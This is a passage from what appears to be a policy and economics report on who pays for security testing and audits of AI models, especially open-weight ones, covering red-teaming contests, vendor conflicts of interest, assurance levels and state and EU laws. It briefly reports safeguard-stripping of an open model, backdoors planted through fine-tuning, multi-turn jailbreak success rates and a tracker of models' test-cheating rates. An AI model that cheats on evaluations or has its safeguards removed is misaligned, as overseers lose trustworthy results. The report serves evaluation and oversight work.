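Finding those people is getting harder. The best contestant on the original platform, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. This shortage will probably make good tests more expensive.

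None of the four sponsors is Chinese, although Chinese open-weight models were often the easiest to break in the first contest, some within minutes. Gray Swan can still test these models, since anyone can download them, but it has to find someone other than the developer to pay. The developer of a closed model is an obvious buyer because it controls the deeper access that testers need and has paying customers to reassure.

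Deployers of open-weight models may pay the developer nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

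Airbnb still has to pay for computing. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers and runs most of its AI work on American models. Openness therefore moves some spending from the developer to hosting companies, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone spends the savings on safety. In Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says he expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

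### Why a worthwhile assessment may find no buyer

Even careful deployers may not pay for a test that would help them all. Suppose a thorough assessment of a popular model costs $200,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 deployers. Its total value is

1,000 × $1,000 = $1,000,000,

which is $800,000 more than it costs. But a deployer that bought it alone would spend $200,000 to gain $1,000.

The deployers could share the bill. If 400 of them each paid $500, they would cover the cost and each come out $500 ahead. But if the evaluator publishes the results, the other 600 get them for free, so every deployer would rather let others pay. Unless exactly 399 others pay, a deployer's own $500 doesn't affect whether the assessment happens.

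Economists call published evaluation results a public good because one reader's use doesn't leave less for others, and the evaluator can't easily exclude people who don't pay. The evaluator could show the results only to subscribers, but if 400 of 1,000 deployers subscribed, the other 600 would lose $600,000 of benefit that would cost almost nothing to provide.

Deployers may also not realise what an assessment is worth to them. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) describes AI output as largely a "credence good", meaning buyers often can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Safety is even harder to judge, because a dangerous fault may not show up for years.

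Model hubs avoid this problem because they serve all the deployers at once. A hub would pay for the assessment if it expected to gain more than $200,000, for instance by keeping 400 business customers who each bring in more than $500 of profit. This works best for cheap, automatic checks, and a hub can afford to scan every file. Assessing the behaviour of Hugging Face's more than 200,000 text-generating models at $200,000 each would cost over $40 billion, so a hub could assess only a few models this thoroughly.

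Grants work because a funder can count the benefit to all 1,000 deployers. The grant for BELLS-O paid for a comparison that any deployer can read, including those that would never have bought one. But the funder chooses the subject, and a government institute may care a lot about biological weapons and little about whether an insurer's assistant leaks claim details.

Companies also publish assessments to win customers. If just five of the 1,000 deployers bought a product after reading the results, and each sale earned the company $40,000 in profit, the assessment would pay for itself. This sales motive also gives the company a reason to prefer alarming findings.

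An evaluator can instead give away the general result and sell work that helps only one customer. For example, it could publish its assessment of the original DeepSeek model and charge the insurer $10,000 to test the fine-tuned claims model. If each test costs $6,000 to run, the $4,000 margin from each of 50 customers would cover the $200,000. Other deployers can't free-ride on the insurer's test, because none of them runs that model. Protect AI's paid gateway worked in much the same way, since each customer needed its own.

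Sarantinos, who works for the company Veltisto, proposes adding the cost to the price of running models. An independent "expert" would test models and hosting companies, send each customer's requests to a suitable one, and charge slightly more than it paid. If the 1,000 deployers each spent $20,000 a year through the expert, a 1% margin would raise $200,000. But deployers that run models on their own machines would contribute nothing and could still read any grades the expert published.

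Companies that bear the losses can also share the cost of testing. Sarantinos gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical equipment because they didn't want to cover buildings with untested wiring. Insurers that cover losses from AI failures could set up a similar body to test widely used models. Each insurer would save money on claims, and they could require customers to use models that had passed.

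Real deployers also differ far more than the example assumes. DoorDash told investigators that it had spent $5,000 or more running each of 25 Chinese model families, according to Bot Mutiny. It might need up to six months to replace a model built into a larger system. Six months of engineers' work could well cost more than $200,000, so a company in that position might pay for the whole assessment itself. It would have little reason to publish the results, and small deployers would be no better off.

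### Which income needs open weights

Some of these businesses would lose most of their customers if developers stopped releasing weights, while others would barely be affected. The table sorts the services by how their income would probably change.

| Service | Without open weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning public model hubs | Most income would go | Customers of closed models receive no model file |
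| Scanning a company's own model files | Much would remain | Companies would still train and exchange private models |
| Retraining and quantising released models | Most would go | Outsiders could change a model only if its developer let them |
| Hosting and help with self-hosting | Most would go | The developer or its chosen partners would run the model |
| Checking hosted models against public weights | Most would go | Customers would have no reference copy |
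| Filters and permission controls | Much would remain | Deployers add their own checks to closed models too |
| Red teaming | Most would remain | Developers of closed models already pay for it |

Protect AI's business already covered several of these rows. Besides scanning files, it sold red teaming and protection for models in use, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI*. After buying the company, Palo Alto Networks put its technology into Prisma AIRS, a platform that also covers AI agents and checks how a company has set up its AI systems (RTTNews, *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI*, 2025). Palo Alto Networks now lists model security as one of the platform's six parts, and most of the others would be just as useful to a company that had only closed models.

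That list doesn't show how much the company earns from each item. Palo Alto Networks divides its reported revenue into products ($1.80 billion in the 2025 financial year), subscriptions ($4.97 billion) and support ($2.45 billion), without separating AI security from firewalls. The sale price doesn't show the breakdown either, because the buyer may have wanted the red-teaming tools or the staff more than the scanner.

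Gray Swan depends less on openness because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all keep the weights of their best models private and still pay for outside testing or prizes. A company that only retrains or hosts open-weight models would struggle badly without them.

Filter companies' revenue depends partly on openness. If deployers that now run open-weight models themselves switched to closed ones, many would make do with the protection included in the service. Filter companies could sell to the developers of closed models instead, but they would then have a handful of powerful customers rather than thousands of small ones.

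Open weights are unlikely to disappear overnight, since nobody can recall the copies that people already have. A more realistic threat is that developers keep their best new models closed or release them on stricter terms. Some Chinese developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Hosting companies would then be left with ageing models and lose customers over a few years.

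### Free tools and safer models as competitors

Open tools can also take business from the companies that sell protection. Every publisher that switches from pickle to Safetensors removes a reason to pay for a pickle scanner. Free filters did at least as well as hosted ones in BELLS-O, which makes it hard to charge for detection alone.

Some paid services have quickly become available for free. Protect AI once decoded Lambda layers only for paying customers, but by March 2025, JFrog's free scans on Hugging Face did much the same. A company that charges for better detection may therefore have only a year or two before a rival offers something similar for free.

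Large technology companies can afford to give tools away because they earn their money elsewhere. NVIDIA has released NOOA, a free framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace. Giving it away costs NVIDIA little if it encourages people to run more agents on its chips, but a small company that sells agent testing has no chip revenue to cover the cost of free tools.

Models are also getting harder to attack. In Gray Swan's first contest, clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Fredrikson says developers have made their models substantially more robust since then. A deployer whose model already refuses nearly all harmful requests has less reason to buy a filter for them. But the deployer still needs to protect its own records from leaks, and that need may grow if deployers trust better models with more tasks.

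Vendors can usually still make sales when free software is available, because companies will pay for maintenance and support. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) points out that anyone can sell new products built on open-source code, and cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial software contains such code. Free tools will probably benefit vendors that do custom work for each customer, but they will seriously threaten vendors whose main product is a general-purpose scanner or filter.

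### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, bringing together many companies with a stake in open models. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, named 37 founding partners, including itself. NVIDIA's list has since grown to more than 120.

The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to build free defences for AI agents that anyone can inspect and adapt. Members have offered existing projects, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors and HPE's system for verifying agents' identities. The alliance has also asked for comments on SAFE, an exchange described in its *AI security has to be built in the open*. SAFE would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn the companies affected and turn repeated failures into shared safeguards. It would be a public good much like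 the $200,000 assessment, and the alliance's larger members can easily afford it.

Its members have clear commercial reasons to support open weights:

- NVIDIA sells chips to deployers and hosting companies.
- Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and JFrog sell security products.
- Fireworks AI hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face distributes them.
- Mistral develops them.
- DoorDash saves money by using them.

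OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on NVIDIA's list. But OpenAI and Google signed a separate letter that month defending open-weight models, along with more than 230 other companies, so support for openness extends beyond the alliance.

In its announcement, the alliance asks governments to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It opposes "blanket restrictions" on the most capable open systems, arguing that such restrictions would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. The Linux Foundation accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace. It wants governments to respond to demonstrated harms with targeted measures.

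These arguments could be right even though they suit the members. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its defenders did need a model they could run themselves. But that is one incident, and it doesn't show how often open models help attackers. The alliance also says companies and governments should invest in shared test data, attack simulators and red-teaming tools. Public money for these would help small deployers, and some of it would probably go to alliance members.

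### A proposed ban on Chinese models in federal work

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, want much tighter limits. On November 20, 2026, they published the results of an investigation that began in April. The investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also asked whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

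The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also fear misuse. Bot Mutiny reports that someone could strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, the developer of GLM, for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

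Their 12 recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They also include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and regular government evaluation of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal agencies' own systems and allow a narrow set of waivers. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

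A ban would most directly cut demand for services tied to Chinese models. A contractor that stopped using Qwen would no longer pay anyone to host it, fine-tune it or test it for backdoors. According to the House investigation, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the previous year. Some providers could therefore lose a lot of revenue, though only a fraction of those downloads would have been for federal work.

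The same ban would create work checking software for Chinese models. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an outside developer identified it. A contractor that buys software from dozens of suppliers could also be using a Chinese model without knowing it. Even contractors that never chose one would therefore need inventories, bills of materials and perhaps tests that compare a product's answers with those of known models.

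A ban on Chinese open-weight models could raise or lower contractors' total spending, depending mostly on which models they switch to and how many of them have to prove they comply. Suppose 1,000 contractors each spend $20,000 a year on protecting Chinese open-weight models. After the ban, those that switch to American open-weight models still spend $20,000, while those that switch to closed models spend $5,000. Each also pays $4,000 a year to show that it has no Chinese models left.

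| Situation | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Before the ban | $20.0 million |
| After the ban, half choose American open-weight models | $16.5 million |
| After the ban, 80% choose American open-weight models | $21.0 million |
| Half choose them, and 3,000 other contractors must also prove compliance | $28.5 million |

These amounts are invented, but they show how security companies could lose from the ban itself and still gain from the paperwork. With these numbers, and without the 3,000 extra contractors, spending would rise only if more than 73% of users chose American open-weight models. That share may be optimistic, since the best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress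 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill could lead more users to choose American models.

The new money might also go to different companies, because a firm that specialises in fine-tuning Qwen can't easily start supplying compliance records. Moving customers to new models would create some extra work, but DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so much of that work would be brief.

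Purchasing rules can exclude open-weight models without mentioning China. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, drafted a contract clause that would have made contractors pass certain duties on to the publishers of the models they used. NVIDIA objected that a publisher with no link to the government couldn't meet these duties, so contractors couldn't use its model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells data software to governments, objected that it couldn't take responsibility for models it didn't control.

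GSA later revised the clause and made it mandatory from October 19. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), contractors must supply documentation and testing methods on request to show that a model follows the government's "unbiased AI principles". A company that sells access to its own closed model can write these documents itself. A contractor that downloaded a model may have to run the tests or hire someone to run them, so this rule could also create customers for third-party testers.

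Other proposals would create demand without a ban. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to set out good practice for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, including how to test the models' security. An article in War on the Rocks suggests the department could require model hubs to document where models come from and scan them automatically. Both proposals would suit providers better than a ban, because Chinese models would stay in use and would still need checking.

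Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, wants agencies and contractors to stop using Chinese models because they may contain backdoors and "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He is right about the limits of current tests. But anyone who fine-tunes a model, including an American one, can plant a backdoor in it, so contractors would still need tests after a ban.

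If the insurer handled claims for a federal health programme, it might have to give up its DeepSeek-based model. The software firm could fine-tune an American model on the same insurance documents, and the insurer would then have to pay for new tests.

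## Independence of providers and rules for audits

Many of the companies that could test the insurer's model would profit from a particular result. A security vendor may sell more filters if it reports that models are easy to break, while an evaluator that works for developers may win more contracts if it reports that their models are safe. Good testers can still work honestly, but the insurer should find out who paid for a result, what else the tester sells and whether anyone else has checked it.

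### A vendor that publishes a risk and sells the remedy

In a 2025 Cisco study, multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models succeeded 64% of the time on average. Cisco ran the tests with AI Validation, part of its own AI Defense security product. In a disclaimer near the start, Chang and colleagues write that the findings are meant to highlight potential risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". They advise readers to install third-party guardrails and conclude that the models pose significant risks in production without AI security products.

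Cisco partly guarded against bias by choosing the single prompts at random and using another company's model to judge the longer conversations. It also earns nothing from much of its advice, such as writing stricter standing instructions and limiting what a model can connect to.

Cisco tested how vulnerable the models were to attack but didn't compare attack success with and without guardrails, so its study gives a buyer no reason to think that a particular guardrail would help. Chang and colleagues cite research in which persistent attackers got past most of 12 defences more than 90% of the time. They take this as a reason to use several layers of protection, but a buyer could also take it as a reason to doubt any vendor's filter until someone has thoroughly tested it against attacks.

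A vendor can also raise its headline figure through the choice of prompts. For future tests, Chang and colleagues suggest drawing perhaps 40% to 50% of the prompts from the kinds of attack that worked best. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it changes the average. Suppose the best attacks succeed 30% of the time and the others 8%. If the best attacks make up a fifth of the test, the overall rate is

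0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 8% = 12.4%.

If they make up half, the rate is 19%, although the model hasn't changed. Cisco's 2026 study favoured successful prompts in this way.

Before buying a filter, an insurer should ask for results from the same attacks run with the filter on and off, using prompts the vendor didn't choose.

### Evaluators that depend on developers, and scanners with new owners

Evaluators paid by developers are under pressure to report favourable findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a fixed fee doesn't remove this pressure, because the evaluator may still expect the next contract to depend on a favourable finding. Unpaid evaluators can face the same pressure, since the developer of a closed model decides who may test its next model before release. The paper compares this dependence on developers with financial auditing, where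 the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors relying on a few large clients.

Open weights remove the pressure over access, though a developer can still stop paying for tests.

Gray Swan's tracker shows how hard it is to tell whether payment affects results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the lowest cheating rates, are Gray Swan customers. But Google DeepMind is also a customer, and one of Google's models had the highest rate. Customers may also score well because earlier tests helped them fix their models. The pattern is therefore poor evidence of favouritism, but outsiders can't rule favouritism out while the test items are private.

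A change of ownership can create a conflict of interest that didn't exist when customers first came to trust a tool. Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI in 2025, now owns a scanner that rates public model files and sells a platform that protects companies from unsafe ones. It also belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance alongside NVIDIA and Mistral, whose files the scanner may have to rate. These ties aren't evidence that any verdict has changed. Hugging Face shows the most severe of several scanners' verdicts, so one vendor can't hide a danger that another reports.

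### How often does anyone repeat a test?

Open weights let rivals and academics repeat a vendor's test on the same model, and they sometimes check published claims. JFrog and several academic teams revealed the disagreement among file scanners by examining other companies' verdicts. Outside tests also showed that leading tamper-resistant methods were much weaker than their developers had reported. There is no good count of how often people do such checks. Most of these examples are new tests of a tool or method, and exact repeats of a vendor's test on a model seem to be much rarer.

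Rivals also check some claims more eagerly than others. JFrog could win customers by exposing rivals' false alarms. A company that sells filters has no similar reason to question Cisco's finding that unfiltered models are easy to attack, since the finding helps every company that sells filters. Academics have less money at stake, but they may get little credit for confirming a known result.

Private prompts are the other obstacle. Chang and colleagues say their method prioritises reproducibility, but warn that repeating the runs "may not be straightforward". If a university used its own prompts and got 40% where Cisco got 80%, nobody could tell whether Cisco had exaggerated or the university's attacks were weaker.

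A vendor could have its grading checked without publishing its prompts by giving an outside researcher 200 randomly chosen conversations, in confidence, to judge again. If the researcher disagreed with 20 of the verdicts, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. This check would not test whether the prompts were a fair choice.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call for frontier AI audits that are more thorough than one-off tests. They define such an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Their organisations include METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which assess AI companies or their models and could gain from more demand for audits.

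They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A developer might protect its main product well but give one customer a version with weaker safeguards. It might also run a secure API but leave the weights poorly guarded on its internal network, where someone could steal them and run them without the API's filters.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The prices are rough guesses, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

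| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, training records, incident reports and staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
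| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a well-hidden training run. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should work even against a company or government determined to cheat, and the paper suggests that such audits could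 one day help the United States and China verify an AI safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. A buyer who sees "independently audited" should therefore ask about the level, because an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, provides little information about the company as a whole.

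### Who pays the auditor

The paper borrows most of its independence rules from finance. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before doing work that involves their former employer. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting and disclose their financial ties. A public body should inspect their work and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

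Auditors should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the usual limit on fees from a single client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. If all clients paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven to meet a 15% limit and at least ten to meet a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues think the limit might have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that also tests models for deployers could stay under the limit more easily, but to remain independent it couldn't sell those deployers filters too.

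The paper discusses several ways to pay auditors without taking money directly from the company under audit:

- Insurers that cover AI losses could pay.
- A regulator could collect and distribute the money.
- Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work could pay.
- An industry body could charge a levy.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence about how well they work. But they call for progress by the end of 2026 and would require outside payment at AAL-3.

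A levy could suit open-weight models, whose developers may earn nothing from most users. If hosting companies earned $100 million a year from a popular model, a 0.5% levy would raise $500,000, about the price of an AAL-1 audit. Companies that run the model on their own machines would still benefit without paying.

### Auditing an open-weight model

The paper deals mainly with closed models, and Brundage and colleagues say that only part of it applies to open weights. Its levels combine access to a model with access to the company that made it, but releasing weights gives outsiders only the first. Anyone can study DeepSeek's released weights as closely as an AAL-3 auditor could, but outsiders need DeepSeek's permission to interview its staff or examine its training data and unreleased models.

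A small open-weight developer may not be able to afford even AAL-1, but it could inexpensively show outsiders drafts of its risk assessment, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The outsiders sent OpenAI criticisms and recommendations. A small developer could also tell evaluators which tests it ran and which it skipped.

Audit results can stay valid longer for open-weight models than for closed services. An audit of a closed service may go out of date within days if the developer changes a filter, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse when something important changes. For an open-weight model, the auditor can record the hash of the exact file tested. The finding then continues to apply to that file, though new attack methods may make it less reassuring.

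An auditor of a model hub could regularly repeat the kind of upload test that Digregorio and colleagues ran on Hugging Face's scanners. The rules on financial ties are also easy to apply to a hub, which could publish who supplies each scanner, who pays for it and what else the supplier sells.

The paper leaves out companies that only deploy other people's models, but the insurer could use the paper's advice on audit reports. The auditor should state what it examined, what it left out, and which model, filters and permissions it tested, and should confirm that policyholders get the same set-up. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that only deploys others' models is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An auditor could therefore check the insurer's permission rules thoroughly and still have to treat much of DeepSeek's training as unknown.

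### When the developer is abroad or has moved on

If a developer won't commission tests of its model's weights, others can. A hosting company earns money from the model and can give the auditor access to its own systems. A group of deployers or an insurer of AI risks could share the cost. Government institutes can choose a model to test because it matters to the public, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

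None of them can make a foreign developer cooperate. China requires companies to store personal information and "important data" within the country and to get approval before sending it abroad, and US controls restrict some transfers to China. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before deployment. The Kimi K3 tests in July were an improvement, although the model was already available as a hosted service.

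When a company refuses access without a good reason, financial auditors report the refusal and may draw a negative conclusion. An auditor could do the same with an uncooperative AI developer. If the developer has gone out of business, there may be nobody to ask. An insurer that buys a claims model from a software firm should therefore get the firm's training records and test results at the time of purchase.

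### Which companies the law covers

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models. Of these, only the Illinois law directly requires an independent audit.

| Law | Open-weight developers | Fine-tuners | Deployers | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies above 10^26 training operations; audits only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Probably only if their own training exceeds the threshold | No audit duty | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
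| California SB 53 | Same computing and revenue thresholds | Probably the same | No audit duty | Large developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same computing and revenue thresholds | Probably the same | No audit duty | Large developers must describe their use of outside assessors and how far they took part |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Applies, with lighter duties for some open-source models | Only after very large changes | No duty under the general-purpose rules | The voluntary code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

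The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words. Both require large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, which implies that lawmakers expected some developers to release theirs.

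The computing threshold may exclude many open-weight models anyway. A common estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

Training on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^24 operations for a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. That is 7% of the American threshold, although later training would add to the total. A company can therefore publish a capable model without falling under any of the three state laws.

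The rule for fine-tuners is less clear, because the laws count the original training together with any later fine-tuning. This could be read as making anyone who adapts a huge model a frontier developer. But New York's definition covers a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens of insurance documents would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly a four-millionth of that amount, so the software firm is almost certainly outside the law.

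### What an Illinois audit will check

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may choose and pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor's staff to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

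The Illinois requirement is weaker than what Brundage and colleagues propose. The Act sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and no waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a company that sells filters to a developer could audit it. The auditor does have to describe any conflicts of interest among its staff, which should help readers judge the report.

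The audit also checks compliance with the law, which may not require testing the model again. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, so a developer whose framework promises little can pass easily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company broke its commitments.

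The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its framework says. The standard was also demanding, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. Still, auditors in Illinois would have much more to check if developers made firmer promises.

The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an auditor could approve a developer whose model often leaks customers' claim details.

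### California and New York

California passed its law first, in September 2025. Lawmakers left out the mandatory audits from an earlier proposal (Silberman and Craig, *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Developers with lower revenue only have to provide a simpler transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

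California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Outside readers have to rely on that explanation, whereas in Illinois an auditor will see the removed information.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. A large developer must state, before or when it releases a model, how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. It could presumably answer that none did. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. New York's financial regulator will have broad power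 to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts general-purpose models with a free and open-source licence and public weights from some documentation duties. A licence that makes large commercial users negotiate separate terms probably wouldn't qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The example model would be at 72% of that threshold, so a somewhat longer training run would bring it under Europe's strictest rules for general-purpose models while leaving it far below the American threshold.

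Someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is far more than the software firm would need.

Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, and can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires independent outside evaluation, including after release, but Brundage and colleagues note that this depends on a developer finding a qualified evaluator. The code also has criteria for treating a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code, so some of the most important publishers of open weights had not committed to outside evaluation under it. According to Özcan and colleagues, because open weights are hard to monitor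 after release, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

The insurer has no audit duty under any of these rules, because they apply to the companies that train models. Illinois's law does penalize "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. But it doesn't define "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file, so the clause probably doesn't apply to deployers. Europe has separate duties for companies that use AI in areas the Act classes as high-risk, and the insurer would need to check whether its claims assistant falls into one of those areas.
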